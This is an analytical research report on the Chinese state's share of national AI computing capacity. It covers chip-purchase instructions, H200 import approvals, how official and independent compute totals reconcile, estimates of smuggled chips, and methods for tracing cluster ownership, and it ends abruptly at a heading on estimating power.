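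Huawei's classification has a large effect on any estimate of the state's share of AI compute. Its Horinger site alone has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 80 EFLOPS at FP16, more than all the AI compute that China Telecom said it owned in June 2026. On the available evidence, Huawei's chips belong in the influenced category, and an estimate that counts them as state-owned should also give the total without them.

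### Instructions on chip purchases

Beijing's instructions to buy fewer Nvidia chips are the clearest test of whether the state can change private computing capacity, because the platforms badly wanted the chips. Washington was willing to allow some sales for part of the period, so the results also show what Beijing could do on its own.

#### From warnings to a ban

The campaign began with warnings in the summer of 2025. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over possible security holes in its chips, and officials reportedly urged private companies to avoid the H20 for sensitive or government-related work, according to MLex. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had issued a much broader instruction, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed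 for China.

On November 5, 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that China's government had banned foreign AI chips from new data centers that had received any state funds (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). The longer version in LexisNexis, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, adds that centers less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and that officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

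The words "any state funds" could cover a private data center with a small local grant. But Shanghai's compute voucher forms for 2026 still list Nvidia chips, so officials there apparently don't treat a subsidy for renting chips as state funding of the data center. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the ban as in force, but it dates from the day the news broke, and the government seems never to have published the ban's text.

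These measures had not removed Nvidia from the market by the end of 2025. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI server market that year and Chinese suppliers had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). The figures cover the whole year, including sales from before the warnings started.

#### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. On January 28 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total. TRT World carried the story as *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing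 recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

Each purchase of Nvidia H200 chips also needed the NDRC's consent, and in mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US licenses let each buyer have up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of these kept off the mainland and steered companies toward Hong Kong. This option was of limited use because Hong Kong has little spare data center space or electricity, as Business Standard (2026) points out.

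By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that on November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, so some of those sold may also be stuck in Hong Kong.

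The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would therefore deliver about 594 EFLOPS at FP16. That is five times China Mobile's total, and 27% of the AI compute China reported for June 2026 if the official figure is at the same precision. Not all of the chips would have sold at once, and some data centers would have lacked space for them. Even so, by withholding approvals, the government probably kept more computing capacity from private firms than any state-owned operator has built.

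#### How the companies responded

The platforms obeyed on the mainland, where they needed the NDRC's approval, and looked for Nvidia chips elsewhere. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that eWeek cites. ByteDance is developing its own chips for running finished models and considering more Chinese suppliers. Both steps are closer to what officials want.

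In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules still allow. The cards would cost over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia may be able to deliver only 5 to 10% of what its partners requested. The orders came a year after the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies to stop buying a similar Nvidia product. Either officials had softened their position, or the companies expected to persuade them to allow the purchases.

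Other buyers used intermediaries. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Procurement records show that even a public university, one with military ties, bought H200s in October, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). A question to the Foreign Ministry, reported in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), named the university as Northwestern Polytechnical University and said it had bought several chips. MIIT, one of the ministries that promote Chinese chips, supervises the university.

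The instructions also addressed how companies use their chips. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let companies buy some H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Of the instructions described here, this one comes closest to dictating how a private firm uses its hardware. The firm still decides which model to train, and officials would need detailed records to notice if it switched an H200 from training to answering users' questions.

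### Is all Chinese compute state-directed?

Some observers think there is no real distinction between state and private compute in China. They argue that the Party can command any Chinese firm, and that firms know this and therefore do what the Party wants even without an order. If they are right, the state directs Alibaba's chips as much as it directs China Telecom's.

There is good evidence that the Party can punish any firm. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from listing its shares and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers, as Global Finance recounts. The H200 case shows that officials can also deny the largest platforms something worth billions of dollars. But in these cases officials were stopping companies from doing something, which takes only a regulator's refusal. To run a useful AI job on Alibaba's cluster,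 officials would need the work of Alibaba's engineers, and the company could claim technical problems or a lack of spare capacity, which officials would find hard to verify.

Companies expect the state to remain involved in their affairs. "The state is not going away, this is the trend for the future," a person briefed on the golden share talks at Tencent told reporters. Companies may still try to limit that involvement. Tencent reportedly sought a friendlier investor, and others do some of their training abroad, which leaves important work on computers that Beijing can't requisition. They train abroad mainly to get access to Nvidia hardware, so this isn't evidence of defiance.

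The argument's last step, that companies will do what officials expect, is its weakest. Companies complied when they needed a permit and officials had said clearly what they wanted. When the instruction was vaguer or harder to enforce, they delayed, bargained or found a substitute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million more Nvidia chips after the 2025 warnings, when the argument implies they would have stopped trying to buy them.

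Beijing's tolerance of what companies do doesn't show that it directs them. Officials seem to have accepted some training abroad because it gives Chinese companies better models without more imports. Counting that tolerance as direction would make the claim of state control impossible to disprove, since both obedience and disobedience would support it. It would also imply that governments everywhere direct whatever they could ban but don't.

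Washington and Nvidia may soon cut off some of the foreign computing capacity that Beijing still lets Chinese companies use. In addition to the US remote-access rule, Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Companies that lose capacity abroad will depend more on chips, electricity and permits at home, giving Chinese officials more leverage over them.

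The argument is right that Beijing can largely determine which chips a private company may openly import in bulk, but it is much less convincing about which jobs those chips run. A confirmed case of a platform interrupting its own training run to do a ministry's work would be much stronger evidence for it than another blocked shipment.

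## How much AI computing capacity China has

Calculating the state's share of China's AI compute requires a national total, but the published totals differ widely. The government reports 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, while multiplying two Epoch AI estimates gives only about 740 EFLOPS for roughly the same date. When both counts cover the same chips, most of the difference disappears, and the Epoch-based total is somewhat higher than the official one.

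### The official series

MIIT and the National Data Administration both publish the national figure. MIIT's vice-minister Xiong Jijun announced the June 2025 total at a conference in Datong, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). MIIT also supplied the 2026 figures in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The National Data Administration published the total for the end of 2025 and the newest total, for July 2026, reported in Gao and Xiang (2026), *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. The earliest figure in the table comes from CAICT.

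| End of | AI compute | Published by | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 EFLOPS | CAICT | FP16 |
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | MIIT | None |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | National Data Administration | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | MIIT | None |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | MIIT | None |
| July 2026 | 2,450 EFLOPS | National Data Administration | FP16 |

MIIT's figures are almost certainly at FP16 too. Its 2026 totals fall between two FP16 figures from the other agency, and its reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026 suggests that the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 was measured at the same precision.

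MIIT and the National Data Administration may not count exactly the same facilities. MIIT's figures for March and June 2026 imply growth of about 100 EFLOPS a month, but MIIT's June figure and the administration's July figure imply growth of 265 EFLOPS in one month, equal to about 268,000 H100s. The administration probably includes some capacity that MIIT leaves out, though July may have been exceptional. Growth rates are more reliable when both figures come from the same agency.

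#### Installed or in use?

The totals appear to include all built capacity, whether or not it is working. In its summary of the administration's annual report, Xinhua describes the country's 13.73 million racks as "in use" and gives AI compute separately. Gao and Xiang write that the eight hubs and the three computing-electricity coordination zones have "built" more than 85% of the national total.

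The gap between built and running capacity can be small. In Pinghu, near Shanghai, the private operator Range had installed 49 EFLOPS and put 46 into operation, according to CAICT, which presents the city as a model for others. Xinhua, citing MIIT, reports that 71.4% of the country's computing facilities were in use in June 2026, but doesn't explain whether this refers to racks, chips or rented capacity. It is very unlikely to mean that 71.4% of the chips were calculating at any given moment. ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate assumes about 20% utilization across all the AI chips available to Chinese users, including those in transit, newly installed or idle between training runs.

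Officials can't directly observe all of this capacity either. By the end of July the national monitoring platform covered 1,450 EFLOPS, or 59% of the total. The figure for the other 1,000 EFLOPS presumably comes from forms that companies and local authorities fill in, such as those for Shanghai's 2025 census. Much less capacity can be scheduled centrally. CCPIT reports that a national trial platform had made 110 EFLOPS "schedulable" by the end of 2025, about 7% of the total at that date.

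### Why another official figure is eight times smaller

A reader looking up China's AI compute at the end of 2024 will probably find a figure of 90 EFLOPS. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) attributes this figure to MIIT and gives it as part of a total of 280 EFLOPS for all kinds of computing. But CAICT's figure for AI compute just three months later was 748 EFLOPS.

Very little of that jump can be real growth. Adding 658 EFLOPS in one quarter would have taken about 665,000 H100s, and in the following quarter the official total rose by only 40 EFLOPS. Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put China's AI compute at 725 EFLOPS for 2024. The telecom operators' accounts also rule out a national total of 90 EFLOPS at FP16. China Mobile had 29 EFLOPS of self-built capacity at the end of 2024 and China Unicom had more than 17, so with a total of 90,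 these two companies alone would have held half of the country's AI compute.

The most likely explanation is a change from FP32 to FP16. The 90 EFLOPS figure belongs to an older series, which MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) used to set targets of 300 EFLOPS of total computing by 2025, with AI compute making up 35%. That series adds ordinary processors and AI chips together, which is easier to justify at FP32 because ordinary processors routinely work at that precision. If the plan's targets had been in FP16, the capacity of China's AI chips alone would have been more than double the target for all computing by March 2025.

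The increase from switching from FP32 to FP16 depends on the chips. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at FP16 as at FP32, while an H20 is only about 3.4 times as fast. If H100-class chips supplied three quarters of a country's FP16 capacity and H20s the rest, its total capacity would be 8 times as high at FP16 as at FP32, so 90 EFLOPS at FP32 would become 720 at FP16. China's real mix also includes many Huawei chips, so this example shows only that the change in precision could account for nearly all of the jump.

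Wider coverage may also have contributed. CAICT acknowledges that traditional government statistics lagged behind new capacity, and says that registering facilities on the China computing power platform has produced a more complete list. Without a figure for the same date at both precisions, the two effects can't be separated. Dividing a state company's FP16 capacity by the 90 EFLOPS figure would make the state's share come out about eight times too high.

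Mixing precisions can also make China's capacity look misleadingly large. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by a test at 64-bit precision. The article notes that MIIT's figure would shrink to roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. Participation is voluntary, and China has stopped submitting its best machines, so the Top500 is no guide to its AI compute at any precision.

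### Counting chips instead

Epoch AI doesn't rely on what data center owners report to the government. It estimates how many chips each designer has delivered, using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports, and then assigns them to groups of buyers. In January 2026 its world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In April Epoch AI put the Chinese share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Together these give:

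15 million × 5% = 750,000 H100-equivalents

750,000 × 0.99 PFLOPS ≈ 740 EFLOPS at FP16

That is 47% of the official figure. However, the two inputs come from different versions of the data. By April the world total had risen to about 20 million H100-equivalents, probably because the January figure didn't yet include the last months of 2025. Five percent of that is 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 990 EFLOPS. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also records an error that had inflated the world total by around 1 million, so China's true share was slightly higher than first reported.

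Epoch AI's later report *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a figure of about 1.2 million for the chips China had legally imported or made itself. That is roughly 1,190 EFLOPS, or three quarters of the official total, before adding anything Epoch AI originally left out.

#### Smuggled chips

The largest omission was chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

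Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up most of that total. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be wrong and for undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000.

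The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80% possible. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this route alone could account for more than a quarter of the central estimate.

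ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000. Epoch AI counts a similar number of chips but assumes that more of them are from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

The official total probably includes at least some of these chips. Selling them isn't illegal in China, and Shanghai's voucher forms list the H100, which US rules bar from the country. Owners may still prefer not to disclose recent purchases, since their suppliers could face prosecution abroad.

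#### Smaller Chinese designers

Epoch AI's ownership data cover only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei. ChinaTalk adds nine more, including Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Their chips come to about 204,000 H100-equivalents, of which T-Head accounts for 70,500. Adding the missing chips to Epoch AI's figures changes the result considerably:

| Chips counted, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | At FP16 |
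|---|---|---|
| 5% of the January world total | 750,000 | 740 EFLOPS |
| Legal imports and Huawei chips, later estimate | 1.2 million | 1,190 EFLOPS |
| With smuggled chips | 1.86 million | 1,840 EFLOPS |
| With smaller Chinese designers | 2.06 million | 2,040 EFLOPS |

ChinaTalk's own count for the mainland is 1.82 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese designers. The two counts aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. According to a newer estimate based on customs records, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China. Ten percent of 20 million would be 2 million H100-equivalents, in line with both counts.

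### Is the official total too high or too low?

With the missing chips included, the official figure for the end of 2025 is 250 to 450 EFLOPS below Epoch AI's adjusted estimates. Some of this gap exists because Epoch AI counts a chip when its designer records the sale, which can be months before the chip is running in a data center. Unreported chips and an overestimate of smuggling could account for the rest.

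Double counting is one of several other possible errors that would make the official total too high. Officials could have counted the same chips twice if both the owner and a telecom operator that rented them from the owner reported the capacity. At the end of 2025, China Telecom had access to 45 EFLOPS belonging to partners, and China Mobile was probably renting up to about 58 EFLOPS. Counting all of this capacity twice would inflate the national total by only about 6%.

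Sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed of Nvidia's recent chips, could matter more. The official announcements specify FP16 but not whether the ratings assume sparsity. If such chips made up half of China's real capacity and every owner reported the doubled rating, the official total of 1,590 EFLOPS would represent only 1,060 EFLOPS of real capacity. There is no evidence that owners do this on a large scale, but city officials who want to impress Beijing have a reason to quote the larger number.

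The independent counts leave out older chips, but these make little difference to the total. Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017, delivers 0.125 PFLOPS at FP16, so adding 100 EFLOPS would take 800,000 of them.

#### Growth that the chip supply can't fully explain

The growth in the official figures is more doubtful than their level. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. ChinaTalk's total of 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese designers covers roughly two years of deliveries, or about 450,000 a year. On these figures, smuggling and domestic deliveries together supplied around 465,000 H100-equivalents every six months, enough for 460 EFLOPS. Legal imports added little after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025.

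The official total rose by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025 and by 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. Chinese chip production has been growing, so assuming a steady rate understates recent supply, but probably not by enough to explain these increases. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's 2026 output to less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

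The most plausible explanation is that part of the official growth comes from counting chips that were already in the country. On the same assumptions, China had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2025, or nearly 1,400 EFLOPS, when the official figure was 788 EFLOPS. By the end of the year, the official total was much closer to the independent estimates. Over the same months, the government was connecting provinces to its national platform, and the National Data Administration, which may count more widely, took over publishing the figure from MIIT. But owners overstating their capacity could have produced the same pattern in the published totals.

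The real growth is therefore probably lower than the reported 177%. Officials could also meet part of MIIT's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS by counting more of the capacity that already exists.

### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips abroad, which neither the official series nor Epoch AI's ownership data appear to include. ChinaTalk estimates this overseas capacity at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the US company Oracle operates for ByteDance. The estimate also covers Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and allows for undiscovered rentals.

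Adding this capacity to ChinaTalk's mainland count gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 36% of that total is abroad, close to Hutong Research's estimate of roughly 30%. Including the overseas capacity would also lower the state's share. For example, if state-owned companies held 200 EFLOPS, that would be 11% of ChinaTalk's mainland total of about 1,800 EFLOPS, but 7% of the combined total.

ChinaTalk's demand-side article also arrived at 2.8 million. It estimates that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divides by 20%, the share of chips it assumes are in use. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the result depends heavily on that assumption. A 10% share would give 5.6 million, and a 30% share would give 1.9 million.

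The rented chips are at least as valuable as their number suggests, since many are leading Nvidia models that companies can't easily buy in China. Their distance from China matters little for training when all the chips in a run are at one site and only instructions and results travel to and from China. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia this way, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do large training runs from so far away.

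Beijing has less control over the computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad than over chips on the mainland. It can pressure a tenant such as ByteDance, but it can't give orders to Oracle or requisition its servers. A Chinese company may own some of the clusters abroad, which would give Beijing more influence, but those clusters still depend on the host country for power and permits.

### Two totals for measuring the state's share

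The official total for June 2026 is 2,185 EFLOPS. It best matches the telecom operators' figures, which are for the same date and, as far as is known, the same precision. Using the newer July total would slightly understate the state's share, because the operators haven't reported their growth since June.

For the independent total, a reasonable middle value between ChinaTalk's count and Epoch AI's adjusted figures is 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1,900 EFLOPS. Another six months of supply at the earlier pace would bring the total to roughly 2,300 EFLOPS in June 2026, though nobody seems to have made a full count for that date.

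| Mainland AI compute at FP16 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official total | 1,590 EFLOPS | 2,185 EFLOPS |
| Independent total | About 1,900 EFLOPS | About 2,300 EFLOPS (projected) |

The independent total has a wide margin of error. The low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips add up to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the high ends add up to 3 million. The real uncertainty is smaller, because all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A state company with 190 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 would have 10% of China's total under the central estimate, and 6 to 17% across the full range.

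## How ownership and control can be traced from outside

To measure how much AI compute the Chinese state directs, a researcher outside China has to find the clusters, estimate their size, and work out who owns the chips, who supplies the building and who assigns the computing jobs. Public records are good evidence that a large data center exists and fair evidence of its size and owner, but they contain almost nothing about who assigns its jobs.

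### The main kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Capacity, spending and shareholders of listed companies | Unlisted companies and most individual sites | Totals can mix owned, rented and connected chips |
| State purchasing tenders | Type, number and price of the chips a state buyer wants | Most private purchases | The buyer may cancel or receive something else |
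| Project approvals | Location, applicant, planned size and power | The chips later installed | Developers may apply for more than they build |
| Corporate registers | Shareholders of mainland companies | Holding companies abroad and voting agreements | State money can sit behind private-looking funds |
| Chip sales | Rough national totals for each chip model | Most final buyers and smuggled chips | A sold chip may be in storage or another country |
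| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and construction dates | Owners, users and jobs | Analysts can mistake one type of cooling unit for another |
| Lists of known clusters | Many sites in a comparable form | Sites that nobody announced | Open owners are overrepresented |

Filings are most useful for counting state-owned compute, because all three telecom operators have listed companies that report to investors. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that ByteDance, China's biggest data center tenant, files no such accounts and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed. A count based only on filings would therefore overstate the state's share.

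Tenders and approvals can reveal projects long before they open. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes how Bloomberg found these plans in investment documents, tenders and filings. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100. One remote county, Yiwu in Xinjiang, accounted for 80,500 of the planned chips, or 70% of the total. The documents show what developers hoped to install, but not that the chips arrived, and US rules barred their sale to China at the time.

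State-owned China Telecom publishes far more about its capacity than privately owned ByteDance does, so state control can't be the main reason for the lack of published detail about Chinese clusters. The same article attributes that lack to Chinese companies being "state-controlled entities".

Chip sales help check the total. To estimate what the largest American buyers own, Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) starts from Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers supplied about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI does not provide a similar breakdown for mainland Chinese buyers.

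ChinaTalk argues that to learn how China uses computing power, the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, which requires sellers to identify their buyers. This could improve the data on legal chip sales and on capacity rented abroad, but would reveal little about Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia.

Lists of data centers combine several kinds of evidence. SemiAnalysis follows more than 1,000 Chinese facilities run by over 60 operators and tries to identify each building's tenants. Everlyn and colleagues estimate the country's data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, of which the state-owned operators hold a third. They report that earlier estimates differed by a factor of 15. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it, so a list of building owners would not link the company to most of the sites where it keeps its chips.

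These figures measure the power capacity of all data centers, including those with no AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it. Other researchers therefore can't easily check which tenant SemiAnalysis assigns to which building.

Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) lists 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers. At least 88 have documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. The list is useful for deciding which sites to investigate, but a supplier's military ties don't show who controls the chips it delivered.

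### Building a list of clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. By March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A center the size of Wuhan's, with about 400, would have been too small if it had opened then, so the rule leaves out many of the newer city-owned centers.

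The researchers ran automated Google searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, using phrases such as "AI Supercomputer" and "H100 Cluster". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which produced about 2,500 possible systems. They also used the Top500 list of supercomputers, results from an AI hardware benchmark, and Epoch AI's records of how developers trained well-known models.

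English search phrases miss many Chinese systems, so two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong. The team also used published Chinese lists, and an Epoch AI employee rechecked most of the Chinese entries. The team withheld the rest of its method for China from the paper, but other researchers can request it.

The full dataset had 825 entries, including older systems. The team kept 470 and removed 355 that a simple tally of announcements would have included. Of those removed, 99 were too small or otherwise unsuitable, 92 were possible duplicates, 36 might be spread over several sites, 15 were too uncertain and 113 were only planned.

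#### Public, private and state-owned

Pilz and colleagues classified a system as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. They used a mixed category for joint ownership and for private projects that received more than 25% of their funding from a government. They had no separate category for state-owned companies, so China Telecom's clusters count as private. So does a computing center that a city owns through an investment company, unless the project qualifies as mixed.

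The distinction works reasonably well in the United States, where the government rarely owns large technology companies. In China it puts the three state-owned telecom operators in the same group as Alibaba. The study's finding that companies own about 80% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity therefore can't be used to calculate the Chinese state's share.

Users of the public dataset can't easily reclassify the Chinese systems. According to Epoch AI's description of the data fields, 473 of 482 records show a sector but only 284 name an owner. Most of the records without an owner are probably Chinese systems, whose identities Epoch AI hides. A user can see that one of these clusters belongs to a company, but not whether the company is ByteDance or China Telecom.

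#### Coverage and bias

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. For China, they compared their FP16 total with figures from the research firm IDC. The dataset included 42 of 417 EFLOPS (10%) at the end of 2023 and 146 of 725 (20%) a year later. IDC's figure for China grew by 74% in that year, but the dataset's total more than tripled because it also covered a larger share of the country's capacity.

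Coverage of individual companies was much less even. The dataset included about 43% of Meta's reported H100s but only 3% of ByteDance's reported Nvidia Hopper chips and none of Tencent's. Coverage of Chinese companies may be somewhat better than this, because the dataset records the performance of some Chinese systems but not their chip type. Chinese announcements often leave out the number of chips or the precision. Others give one total for a whole computing zone, or only the number of server racks.

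Uneven coverage distorts estimates of the state's share more than low coverage does. Suppose the state owns 30% of a country's capacity, and a survey finds 40% of state capacity but only 10% of private capacity. The survey will have found state systems equal to 12% of the country's capacity and private systems equal to 7%, so the state's share of the sample will be 63%, more than twice the true figure. The researchers think they probably covered government systems much better than company systems. Multiplying everything they found by five or ten would correct the total but not the state's share.

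### Sources that have closed or narrowed

China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. Pilz and colleagues think sanctions were the likely cause, because the US government had repeatedly restricted Chinese supercomputing centers and their suppliers after China announced new machines. The chip export controls that began the same year gave owners another reason to be discreet, particularly if they had bought smuggled chips.

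Pilz and colleagues report that some Chinese websites lost information, or had their original content replaced with malware, after foreign reports cited them. The paper doesn't identify who was responsible, so these changes don't prove an official campaign. The researchers kept their Chinese search methods private because of them.

The public dataset is anonymous for the same reason. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made China less open. The public version also leaves out links to the sources, according to the dataset's page, *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data.

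Rounding makes individual entries unreliable. A cluster with 14,900 chips is listed as having 10,000, and one with 15,100 as having 20,000. These errors partly cancel out in a large total, but without names or exact sizes, other researchers can't match the entries to a list of state-owned sites or remove duplicates.

Other sources remain useful. The number of Chinese systems the team added fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. Corporate registers were open enough in August 2026 for WireScreen to trace the owners of leading start-ups, and local governments still announce some completed buildings. Any of these pages could disappear, so researchers should save a copy the day they find it. Epoch AI generally links to archived copies of its sources.

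### Following shareholders to their final owners

WireScreen's work on Moonshot AI shows how to trace state money through a corporate register. The first step is to find the right company, because a Chinese operating company's legal name often doesn't include its brand. Moonshot's main business belongs to Beijing Moonshot AI Co. No government body holds shares in that company directly, but an unnamed growth fund holds 11.8% and a technology fund holds 4%.

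WireScreen then looked up the investors in each fund and partnership, and the owners of those investors, until it reached people or institutions with no owners to trace. If a city's finance bureau had supplied 10% of the growth fund's money, the bureau's indirect stake in Moonshot would be 10% of 11.8%, or about 1.2%.

Tracing the ownership identified more than 30 final owners, including the government bodies that together hold 18.1%. The two largest funds, the growth fund and the technology fund, hold only 15.8% between them, so tracing them alone would have missed at least 2.3 percentage points of the government stake, which must come through other shareholders.

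The register's main weakness is that it doesn't show who owns companies registered outside mainland China. Many start-ups have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, often with a Hong Kong company beneath it, and foreign investors and founders may hold their shares in the Cayman company. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from around 15% to 36%, and neither company has confirmed a figure. A stake in the holding company can't simply be added to stakes in the Beijing company, because the percentages refer to different companies.

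In an extreme case, the last register WireScreen has for StepFun, from before the company's restructuring in April 2026, shows its founder with 99%, although Tencent and state-backed investors had also put money into the company. Some of them probably held their shares abroad. WireScreen grades each of its figures as filed, measured, reported or assessed, so readers can tell which numbers come from official documents and which WireScreen worked out itself.

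The same steps could show whether Volcano Cloud (Datong), the company that applied for a power connection in Shanxi, belongs to ByteDance. They would not prove that Volcano Cloud owns the chips at the site, because another company in the group or an outside investor could have bought them. Linking a shareholder to computing capacity therefore takes both a register that shows who owns the company and a contract, tender or disclosure that shows the company owns the chips.

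### From a satellite image to a number of chips

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the site's capacity, since nobody outside Huawei has counted its chips. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

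#### Finding the AI buildings

The campus near Hohhot has West, South and North zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The researchers looked for cooling equipment because AI servers give off much more heat than ordinary servers in the same space. The North zone had very little, so they excluded it. They counted four buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South.

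Satellite images also gave evidence of which buildings were working. In one image, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. Backup generators and a finished car park were weaker signs. By these tests, three of the four buildings were operating, and the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

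#### Estimating power

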